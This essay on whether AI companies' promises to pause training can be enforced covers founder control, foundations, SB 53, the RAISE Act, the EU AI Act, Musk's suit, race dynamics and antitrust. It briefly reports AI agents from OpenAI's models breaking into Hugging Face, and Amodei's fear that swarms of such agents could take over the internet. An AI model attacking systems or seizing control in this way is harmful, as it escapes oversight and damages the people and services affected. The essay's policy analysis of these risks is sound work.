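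Anthropic's filing calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". But their special votes protect whatever they decide, including a decision to carry on. Popular AI reports that if most of the remaining founders cannot agree, these votes will generally follow those of ordinary shareholders. The founders might well be divided over an expensive halt, and ordinary shareholders, whose influence the founders wanted to limit, would then decide any shareholder vote.

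Roberto Tallarita of Harvard discussed what would make safety commitments last in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026). His earlier research suggests that freeing a company's leaders from shareholders gives them no reason to use that freedom for anyone else. With Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, he studied more than a hundred sales of American companies to private equity firms, in states whose laws let directors consider workers and communities as well as shareholders. The directors negotiated gains for shareholders, and often for executives and themselves, but in the great majority of cases obtained no protection for anyone else.

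Anthropic's founders differ from those directors. They chose a public mission at the start and have pledged to give away most of their shares. A director selling a company is also about to leave it, and may never see the workers again. But the study is still a reason not to treat permission as a safeguard. In February 2026, the founders withdrew Anthropic's promise to pause. This was months before the public could buy shares, so votes by public shareholders cannot have been the reason.

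### Companies that foundations own

Foundations have controlled large businesses in northern Europe for more than a century. Danish examples include the brewer Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk, which makes the drug Ozempic. By one widely quoted estimate from research led by Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School, about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for forty years, compared with 10% of others. In 2018 Thomsen and three colleagues also found that these companies borrow less and replace their managers less often.

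The survival figures somewhat overstate the benefit of foundation ownership, because a founder is more likely to leave a healthy company to a foundation than a failing one. They are still evidence against the idea that a business needs profit-seeking owners to succeed. The foundation's independence may also matter. Henry Hansmann and Thomsen compared 113 foundation-owned Danish companies over 2003–2008 and found that those with more distance between the foundation and the company's management performed better. OpenAI has little such distance, because the boards of its foundation and company overlap.

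Foundations can also win a fight with a board. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 28% of Novo Nordisk's shares but 77% of the votes. It quarrelled with the company's board over how fast to change the company and, unlike OpenAI's directors in 2023, did not have to back down. In October 2025 the chairman and six other directors announced that they would leave, and the foundation's own chair took over as chairman the following month.

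But the foundation wanted the company to compete harder, so investors and employees had much less reason to revolt than if it had ordered the company to stop selling its best drug. These studies measure profit, debt and survival. They support the claim that a foundation can own a good business for a long time, but offer almost no evidence on whether it would halt one.

### Ben & Jerry's

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's is a rare case of an independent board trying to stop something its owner wanted to continue. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a separate board that had authority over the brand's social mission and whose members chose their own successors. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Palestinian territories occupied by Israel.

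The decision was expensive for Unilever. Seven American states sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion in total, Fortune reports. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told the magazine the board's members could do as they liked, even if it hurt Unilever, and nobody could easily remove them. He called this "an ill-considered arrangement" and saw the same flaw in OpenAI's old structure.

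But in 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to its local licensee, who carried on selling the ice cream in both Israel and the territories. The independent board sued, a judge refused to block the deal, and the two sides settled. Unilever still controlled the assets, so it could move the work to another company, much as Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's engineers would have done.

Fried was right that the members were hard to remove, but this protection did not last either. In December 2025, the brand's new parent, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, brought in term limits that forced out the board's long-serving chair, Anuradha Mittal.

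## Can the law or outside reviewers hold a company to its own promise?

A company that can replace its directors and rewrite its policies still cannot dismiss a judge or a state attorney general. OpenAI's agreement with California gives the state's attorney general a contract to enforce. Most promises about AI safety have had no such official to enforce them, and several groups of researchers have checked how well companies kept them.

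### How companies have kept voluntary promises

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined a year later. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, guarding them against theft and publishing their limitations. None was a promise to stop, so the companies' record on them only shows how companies treat easier promises.

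*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers independently scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. They disagreed on about a quarter of the answers, and the whole team then settled those. The average score was 53%. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 points, Anthropic 24 and Apple 4. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored nothing for protecting their models from theft.

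The White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments, so the researchers had to rely on what the companies published. A zero meant only that they had found no published evidence, so a company that kept good security measures secret would have scored badly. Other scores were too generous. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images because they had no models that made either.

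At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made promises that came closer to a stopping condition. They said they would publish frameworks for handling severe risks and, as Tech Monitor reported, end work on AI whose risks they could not mitigate. The following February, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most had not fully kept their promises.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks that twelve companies had published on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the field's youth does not fully explain the low scores. The scores do not measure whether companies followed their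 frameworks. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about pausing, which would let them keep their promise without ever pausing.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, has the newest ratings. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

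The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, so its grades partly reflect its own views. The overall grade is also a poor guide to whether a company would stop, because Anthropic's stayed at C+ from the previous edition even though the company had since withdrawn its promise to pause.

### From published policy to legal duty

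*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) attributes the weakness of these promises to their design, in which the companies alone define safety, judge whether they have achieved it and revise their commitments. California, New York and the European Union have each tried to change part of this by attaching legal duties to the companies' frameworks.

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and to follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per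 violation. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, in the words of the law firm Davis Polk. Amendments signed in March 2026 brought the act close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so the duties could become stricter without new legislation.

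The European Union's AI Act goes further and directly requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets its criteria. Signatories also agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This comes closest of the three to a legal duty to stop, but each company proposes its own standard of acceptable risk.

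| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed the Code |
| Must it ever stop? | Only if its framework requires it | Only if its framework requires it | Signatories must, if they judge the risk unacceptable |
| Can a regulator block a model? | No | No | Yes, from the European market |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

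The American penalties are tiny for companies of this size. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. A prosecutor might count each day of forbidden training as a separate violation, but Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as one. A European fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion at Anthropic's revenue rate that quarter, enough to affect a decision about a halt. The European Commission has been able to impose such fines since August 2026, The Next Web reported. It can also block sales of a model in Europe, but a company could keep training the same model in America.

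### Changing the text before it applies

A company can avoid breaking its framework by changing it first. Suppose the invented laboratory expects its new model to break into four practice networks out of ten, when its promise requires a halt at three. It could raise the limit to six and carry on. Under SB 53 it would have to publish the new framework and a justification within thirty days, but no official would have to accept the justification.

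The law may not cover a company's best-known promise. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. California therefore probably could not have enforced the policy's promise to pause, which Anthropic withdrew two months later.

Penalties also give companies a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues found that between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. California had not yet passed its law, so the penalties cannot explain those edits, but a cautious lawyer would now recommend the same changes because of them.

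Supporters of these laws can reply that a company that wants to carry on must now either obey its framework or weaken it where staff, customers and journalists can see, which is better than breaking it in secret. Changing the text later doesn't excuse an earlier violation. A company that sincerely wanted to bind itself could also put a notice period in its framework. If the invented laboratory had put its ninety days in the framework, raising the limit overnight would arguably itself be a violation.

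The case for legal enforcement is strongest in Europe, where a company that deletes a safeguard from its framework still has a legal duty to reduce serious risks. The European Commission could decide that the new text does not meet that duty. In California and New York, a framework that is vague about stopping may be lawful.

### An accusation under SB 53

An early accusation under the California law led to a dispute over vague wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated its Preparedness Framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated High for hacking. The group said the Framework required safeguards against the model acting against its developers' wishes, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it needed those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It said it had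 complied with the law.

California does not appear to have brought a case over the release. If it had, a judge would have had to decide what OpenAI meant by a passage that OpenAI wrote and could clarify before its next release. A numerical threshold like the invented laboratory's "three of the ten practice networks" would leave much less to argue about.

### Musk's suit against OpenAI

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's founding promises without relying on any AI law. He had given $38 million to start it as a nonprofit, and in 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman. He claimed that they had accepted gifts for one charitable purpose and used them for another (breach of charitable trust), and that they had wrongly profited from those gifts (unjust enrichment). He also accused Microsoft of helping.

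A win for Musk could have mattered far beyond OpenAI's corporate structure, because if gifts and public statements can create a trust, a later board cannot escape the founders' promises just by rewriting a policy. Donors can rarely bring such suits, so Musk had done well to reach trial.

At the three-week trial in Oakland, California, Brockman acknowledged that he had agreed with OpenAI's original aim of benefiting humanity without needing to generate financial returns, and that his stake in the business might now be worth more than $20 billion. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* reports that when Musk testified that AI could kill everyone, the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, ruled that such catastrophes were outside the case. The jury therefore heard about the founders' promises about money but was not asked whether OpenAI was being careful enough.

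On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously decided that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring his claims, but the jury found that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it that day and dismissed both claims. Fortune reported that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal and that the judge suggested he might struggle to win.

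The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises or whether Microsoft had helped. They also did not consider OpenAI's defence that Musk had behaved improperly himself by trying to hire its staff for a rival company.

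The case leaves open whether a court would enforce a founding promise, but it shows how hard it is to sue over gradual changes to a company's mission. OpenAI changed in stages between 2019 and 2025. A donor who sued after the first change would have had little harm to point to, while one who waited for a clear pattern could miss the deadline to sue. A broken promise to stop would be simpler in that the company would start or continue a forbidden training run on a particular date, but outsiders might not learn that date for years.

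### What an outside reviewer can do

Reviewers can help with this problem because they may see a breach while it is happening. They cannot fine a company or order it to stop, but their findings can give a regulator or a court evidence to act on. Under SB 53, for instance, a company can face a penalty for false statements about catastrophic risk unless it made them reasonably and in good faith, and good faith would be harder to claim if a reviewer had warned the company in writing.

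Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, describe three ways to check whether a company has followed its framework:

- The reviewer can grade each commitment as written. This is quick, but a vague commitment leaves the result open to interpretation.
- The company or a hired firm can first turn each commitment into specific controls. The invented laboratory's promise to halt might become a rule that its computers suspend the training run within a day of a failed test. The reviewer can then compare the test results with the computer logs. Auditors already use this method in finance.
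- The reviewer can rate how well developed the company's processes are, from improvised to routine. This shows where a company could improve, but it's less useful for proving a particular breach.

All three check whether the company followed its own framework, but a company can follow a bad framework. Anthropic's earlier policy limited its yearly outside reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviews of risk reports that it introduced in 2026 are better because reviewers can challenge the company's conclusions about danger, as METR did over the threshold for automated research.

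Reviewers also depend on the access a company gives them. To warn anyone in time for a halt, they would need to watch the next model being trained, rather than get a report on one finished months ago. If the company chooses and pays them, they may also worry about not being hired again. Anthropic's trust can now approve the reviewers of its risk reports, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

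No American state yet requires outside reviews of whether AI developers follow their own safety frameworks. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required compliance audits from 2030, but the final law does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that standardised external audits of safety frameworks do not exist. California must therefore rely mainly on journalists, whistleblowers and the companies themselves to find out about violations.

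### Amodei's proposals for federal law

In November 2026 Amodei called for a law that would fill many of these gaps. "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," he wrote, in a passage quoted by Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. His outline has five parts:

1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would also have to report serious incidents.
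2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, internal use or training if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Evaluators would work inside each frontier company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
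5. Further rules would limit how fast AI abilities advance across the industry.

The power to block training would be the biggest change. SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave that decision to the company, and the European Commission can only keep a model off the EU market. A federal agency could stop a training run in progress, regardless of what the company's framework allowed or how recently the company had changed it. But Amodei has not defined "unacceptable risk", so the proposal does not yet specify exactly when the agency could act. He does want it to follow a set administrative process, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

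According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to order the suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. Federal officials can therefore already block some releases, but they do so under a law meant for another purpose and without a published test for when a model is too dangerous.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a weaker version of the fourth rule. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that when a model advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research on improving later models. Amodei also wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum standard, so that states could set stricter rules in most areas.

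David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies would shape the rules to keep out competitors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs, while businesses making many small, specialised models could not. The arithmetic partly supports him. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, and one with $500 million would spend 10%.

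Legislators could address much of this concern by exempting small developers, as California does in a law that Anthropic supported. Amodei's proposals are also aimed at frontier models, which few startups can afford to train. The waiting period might help challengers, because it would slow whichever company had the strongest model. But an exemption is also risky, since small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download and alter them.

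Sacks's charge is stronger against giving the government the power to block. A new company with one model and little cash could fail while waiting for approval, and an agency might hire most of its experts from the laboratories it regulates. These are good reasons to set deadlines for decisions and allow appeals, but not to deny the government the power, because a rule can benefit Anthropic and still make AI safer.

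In September, Sacks had proposed relying on product liability instead, which would make companies pay for the harm their products cause (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Developers would not have to wait for approval, and all of them would have a reason to be careful. But courts award damages after the harm, and a company that caused a large enough catastrophe could not pay for it, so liability works better for ordinary accidents than for the disasters that stopping conditions are meant to prevent.

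Congress had passed none of Amodei's proposals by early December. Democrats will take control of both houses in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

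## Does it make sense to stop if competitors carry on?

A federal power to block training could stop every American developer at once. Without one, a company that stops may have to do so alone, and Anthropic argued in February 2026 that this could make the world less safe. If that is right, it would excuse almost any company for withdrawing a promise to stop. The argument has four steps:

1. If one company stops, its competitors will carry on.
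2. Those competitors are less careful.
3. The company that stops will lose its influence over the industry and its ability to do useful safety research.
4. The total risk from AI will therefore be higher than if the company had continued.

### How well the premises hold up

The record mostly supports the claim that competitors will carry on. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused, as Felstead (2026) recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* American companies also worry about China, whose freely downloadable models are catching up, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But the letter came from outsiders, and no leading company had stopped first. OpenAI's training halts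 in the summer of 2026 lasted only weeks, so nobody knows how rivals would respond if a leader stopped for six months and published its reasons.

Whether competitors are less careful depends on which ones would gain. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 ratings, OpenAI scored only slightly below Anthropic, while xAI failed. If Anthropic's customers moved to OpenAI, little care might be lost. Companies are also poor judges of how careful they are compared with their competitors. Felstead points out that each laboratory might believe it is the most careful and conclude that it should keep going, though they cannot all be right. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

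The company that stops would probably lose some influence. Anthropic has said that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider public deliberation it wants. But Amodei wrote in November that a company that is not in the lead can still pull others towards better practices, though less powerfully.

How much a halt would harm safety research depends on how long it lasts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". A company that halted training could spend months studying the models it already had. After several years, though, it might learn little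 from them about the dangers of its rivals' newer models.

### A model of displacement

Even if the first three claims are true, the conclusion does not follow. Let r be the risk that a halt removes, q the share of the halted work that moves to rivals along with customers and staff, and k how many times as much risk the rivals create by doing the same work. Let L be the risk added by lost safety research. The halt lowers total risk only if

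r > qkr + L.

In this invented example, a halt removes one percentage point of catastrophic risk, 40% of the work moves to rivals, and the lost safety research adds 0.2 points. The two columns differ only in how dangerous the rivals are.

| Percentage points of risk (invented) | Rivals 1.25 times as dangerous | Rivals 2.5 times as dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by the halt | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Added by work that moves to rivals | 0.5 | 1.0 |
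| Added by lost safety research | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Change in total risk** | **0.3 lower** | **0.2 higher** |

In the left-hand column, the rivals carry on and are less careful than the company, and the company loses some of its safety research, but stopping still makes the world safer. With these numbers, that holds as long as the rivals are less than twice as dangerous as the company. If the company lost no safety research, rivals who were 10% more dangerous would have to take over about 91% of its work to cancel the benefit.

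The company has to use the halt to improve its safeguards, because resuming with the same ones would mostly postpone the risk. Nobody can measure q or k confidently. A company deciding whether to halt would have to estimate them itself, and in the earlier invented example it would save $1.7 billion by concluding that a halt was useless.

### What a pause could tell others

The model leaves out how a pause would affect observers. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have pushed others to act. They doubt that a risk report would prompt the same reaction if it called the danger unacceptable but still justified releasing the AI model.

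A small chance of such a reaction can matter a lot. Suppose the rivals' models carry five percentage points of risk, and the pause has a one-in-ten chance of leading a government to impose rules that halve that risk. The pause would then reduce expected risk by 0.25 percentage points, enough to reverse the result in the right-hand column.

There is little evidence about how likely one company's pause is to persuade others. Anthropic found that its ambiguous test results made "a weak external case" for action by the whole industry, and a pause based on the same results might also have failed to persuade anyone. When Amodei explained in September why he now wanted a slowdown, he cited the speed at which AI was improving and the break-in at Hugging Face, but not OpenAI's decision to halt training after the break-in.

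Withdrawing a promise can also influence other companies. Williams and Freund worried that others would treat Anthropic's retreat as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already loosened theirs in 2025, so Anthropic did not start the trend.

### An argument that any company can use

Any developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can use this argument, and if they all do, none will stop, however dangerous their models become. The argument may still be correct for whichever company really is the most careful, but that company should be willing to let outsiders make the comparison, and should expect its less careful competitors to stop first.

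Anthropic could have made the same argument in September 2023, when it promised to pause. The open letter had already failed to persuade any laboratory to stop, so the company had good reason to think rivals would carry on. Anthropic says it hoped governments would be coordinating safeguards by the time its models became dangerous. Williams and Freund accept that competition is a real problem, but say Anthropic should in that case have been pushing harder for regulation. Amodei's outline for a federal law meets much of that criticism, though he published it nine months after the company dropped the promise.

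Similar reasoning can justify founding an AI company. If others will build dangerous AI anyway, a more careful group can claim that joining the race makes the world safer. OpenAI's founders saw it partly as a counterweight to Google, and some of its employees later left to found Anthropic. Each new company may have been more careful than the last, but each also brought more money and talent into the race.

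Amodei also argues that Anthropic reduces the danger from other companies' models, because rivals copy its good practices. Its safety framework did spread quickly, but nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced if Anthropic had never existed. The promise to pause used to limit this defence, because it set a point at which the company would stop even if others continued. Without that promise, Anthropic can use the same reasoning to justify continuing at almost any level of danger.

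### Two kinds of race

Axios called the companies' situation a classic prisoner's dilemma. In this game, both sides would be better off if both stopped, but each does better by continuing, whether or not the other stops. It is easily confused with an assurance game, in which each side would prefer to stop if it were sure the other would too. The numbers below are invented, and higher numbers are better for the company making the choice.

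| Outcome for one company | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 3 | 4 |
| It continues and the rival stops | 4 | 3 |
| Both continue | 2 | 2 |
| It stops and the rival continues | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, proof that the rival has stopped does not give a company a reason to stop, because it gains by continuing and taking the lead. There must also be a penalty for continuing after the rival has stopped. If that penalty were more than one point, the game would become an assurance game.

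In the assurance game, good information about what the rival will do may be enough to make stopping sensible. Let p be the chance that the rival stops. Stopping is worth 4p on average and continuing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so the company should stop if p is more than two-thirds. This threshold is harder to reach with more rivals. If four rivals are each 90% likely to stop, independently, the chance that all four do is about 66%, which is just below the threshold if a single holdout would spoil the pause.

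In June 2026 Anthropic described itself as a player in an assurance game, saying it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to say the same, because it too would want its rivals to stop.

In November, Amodei said that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable." If he thought it only infeasible, he might still join a pause once someone found a way to check that others were complying. But he also called it undesirable, which implied that he might not want a full pause even then. He does want everyone to go more slowly, so Anthropic may be in an assurance game over slowing down but not over stopping. Its willingness to admit inspectors is better evidence of its intentions than either statement, since a company that planned to cheat would want to keep them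 out.

### The calls to slow down together

In its June statement, an essay about AI that can build its own successors, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause development, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules. By late July the two companies' positions had moved closer. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, and according to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

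On 12 September Amodei published his own essay. He feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of AI agents as badly behaved as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
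- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance without checks.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman agreed with Amodei and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Hassabis and Elon Musk, whose AI business is now called SpaceXAI, also expressed support. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic rents a lot of data-centre capacity from Musk.

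The four leaders were not promising to stop. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. His summary of the plan did not specify a speed limit, and the other leaders' public replies did not commit their companies to one.

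Critics suspected a commercial motive. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race was dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and objected to letting the industry police itself. A general slowdown can suit the leader, because rivals have less chance to overtake it. This is a good reason for someone other than the leader to set the pace, though it does not make the proposal wrong.

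### Promises that depend on competitors

A company that makes its promise to stop depend on what its competitors do is trying to avoid stopping alone. The effect of such a promise depends largely on what the company must do when it cannot tell what its rivals are doing. Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic's answer changed through three versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Version | How competitors affect Anthropic's safeguards |
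|---|---|
| 2023 | It may loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | It may lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 | It starts with weaker safeguards, and adopts stronger ones if others do or if it has a clear lead |

Under the first two versions of its policy, Anthropic needed evidence that another developer was being careless before it could relax its own requirements. OpenAI's 2025 provision on rivals' releases works the same way. Under the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, the company needs evidence about its rivals before it has to delay. Rivals keep their plans secret, so that duty will rarely apply.

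Anthropic also has a reason to stay uncertain. Williams and Freund report that its old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because this would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. A condition about competitors creates a similar incentive, because a company that must delay only when it has a clear lead can avoid delaying by deciding that its rivals are close behind.

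If two laboratories each promise to stop when the other does, both can continue forever without breaking their promises. To end this stalemate, one has to stop first or both have to accept a common signal. Anthropic recognised this in June when it wrote that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

Felstead summarises a scheme, proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, that includes most of these parts. Models are tested for dangerous abilities. If one fails, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models. Work resumes once the developers have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. In one version, every laboratory signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, so no company has to judge a competitor.

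A promise to stop is more practical if it depends on whether rivals have stopped than if it depends on how far behind they are, because the first condition is much easier to verify. An evaluator with an employee's access could probably confirm within days that a company had suspended a particular training run. Confirming that no rival will soon have a comparable model is harder because it requires a forecast about several companies' secret work.

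Even then, a company could show that the condition held only for the laboratories that let evaluators in. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and according to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps across the industry. Checking Chinese developers would be harder. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline would not let anyone confirm that a training run has stopped.

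A company could also promise to stop briefly before its rivals do. The invented laboratory might halt for one month when its trigger is met, publish its evidence, and extend the halt only if its rivals join. If the $2 billion cost of its six-month halt were spread evenly, one month would cost about $333 million, close to the $300 million it would lose by breaking its word. A one-month halt would prove to rivals that at least one company was willing to stop, and would limit the laboratory's losses if they ignored it.

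### What antitrust law allows

Under American antitrust law, AI companies take a greater legal risk by pausing together than by pausing alone. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. A company that decides by itself to stop runs little legal risk because it has made no agreement. If competitors agree to stop together, a court might treat that as an agreement to limit output, which is normally illegal whatever the reason for it. The legal risk is therefore greater for the kind of pause Anthropic says it would join than for the kind it thinks could do harm.

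Felstead explains that firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a joint pause work but also make it legally dangerous, because they would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Even if a court applied the more lenient "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, safety might not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence. Judges might be more sympathetic if the danger were a global catastrophe, but companies would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out.

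Amodei asked in September for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work. Officials in Washington reacted badly to the request. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that in his personal opinion everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). President Trump also rejected the calls for regulation. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had sought a broad exemption from both Congress and regulators. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

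Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claimed that public statements by the companies' leaders were part of an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They do not object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). To win, they will have to show that the four companies made an agreement and were not just expressing similar opinions on the same day.

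Companies may not need an exemption to find out how regulators would treat a joint pause. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports antitrust experts' views on whether agreements to slow AI for safety should get special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. Some suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies how it views a planned arrangement. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also thinks existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Companies could therefore ask the department to review a specific plan for a joint pause, though a favourable letter would not prevent customers from suing.

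A law requiring every frontier developer to stop at the same threshold would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring. It would also weaken the case for carrying on, since customers and staff could no longer move to an American rival that was still training, only to a foreign one.

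## When has a company held something back, and what did it cost?

Until the law makes every frontier developer stop at the same point, past conduct is the best guide to what a company would do on its own. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had many times "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. OpenAI has also held models back. In most of these cases, the company withheld a finished model from the public but kept building the next one.

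### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It first released a version less than a tenth of the size, then two larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

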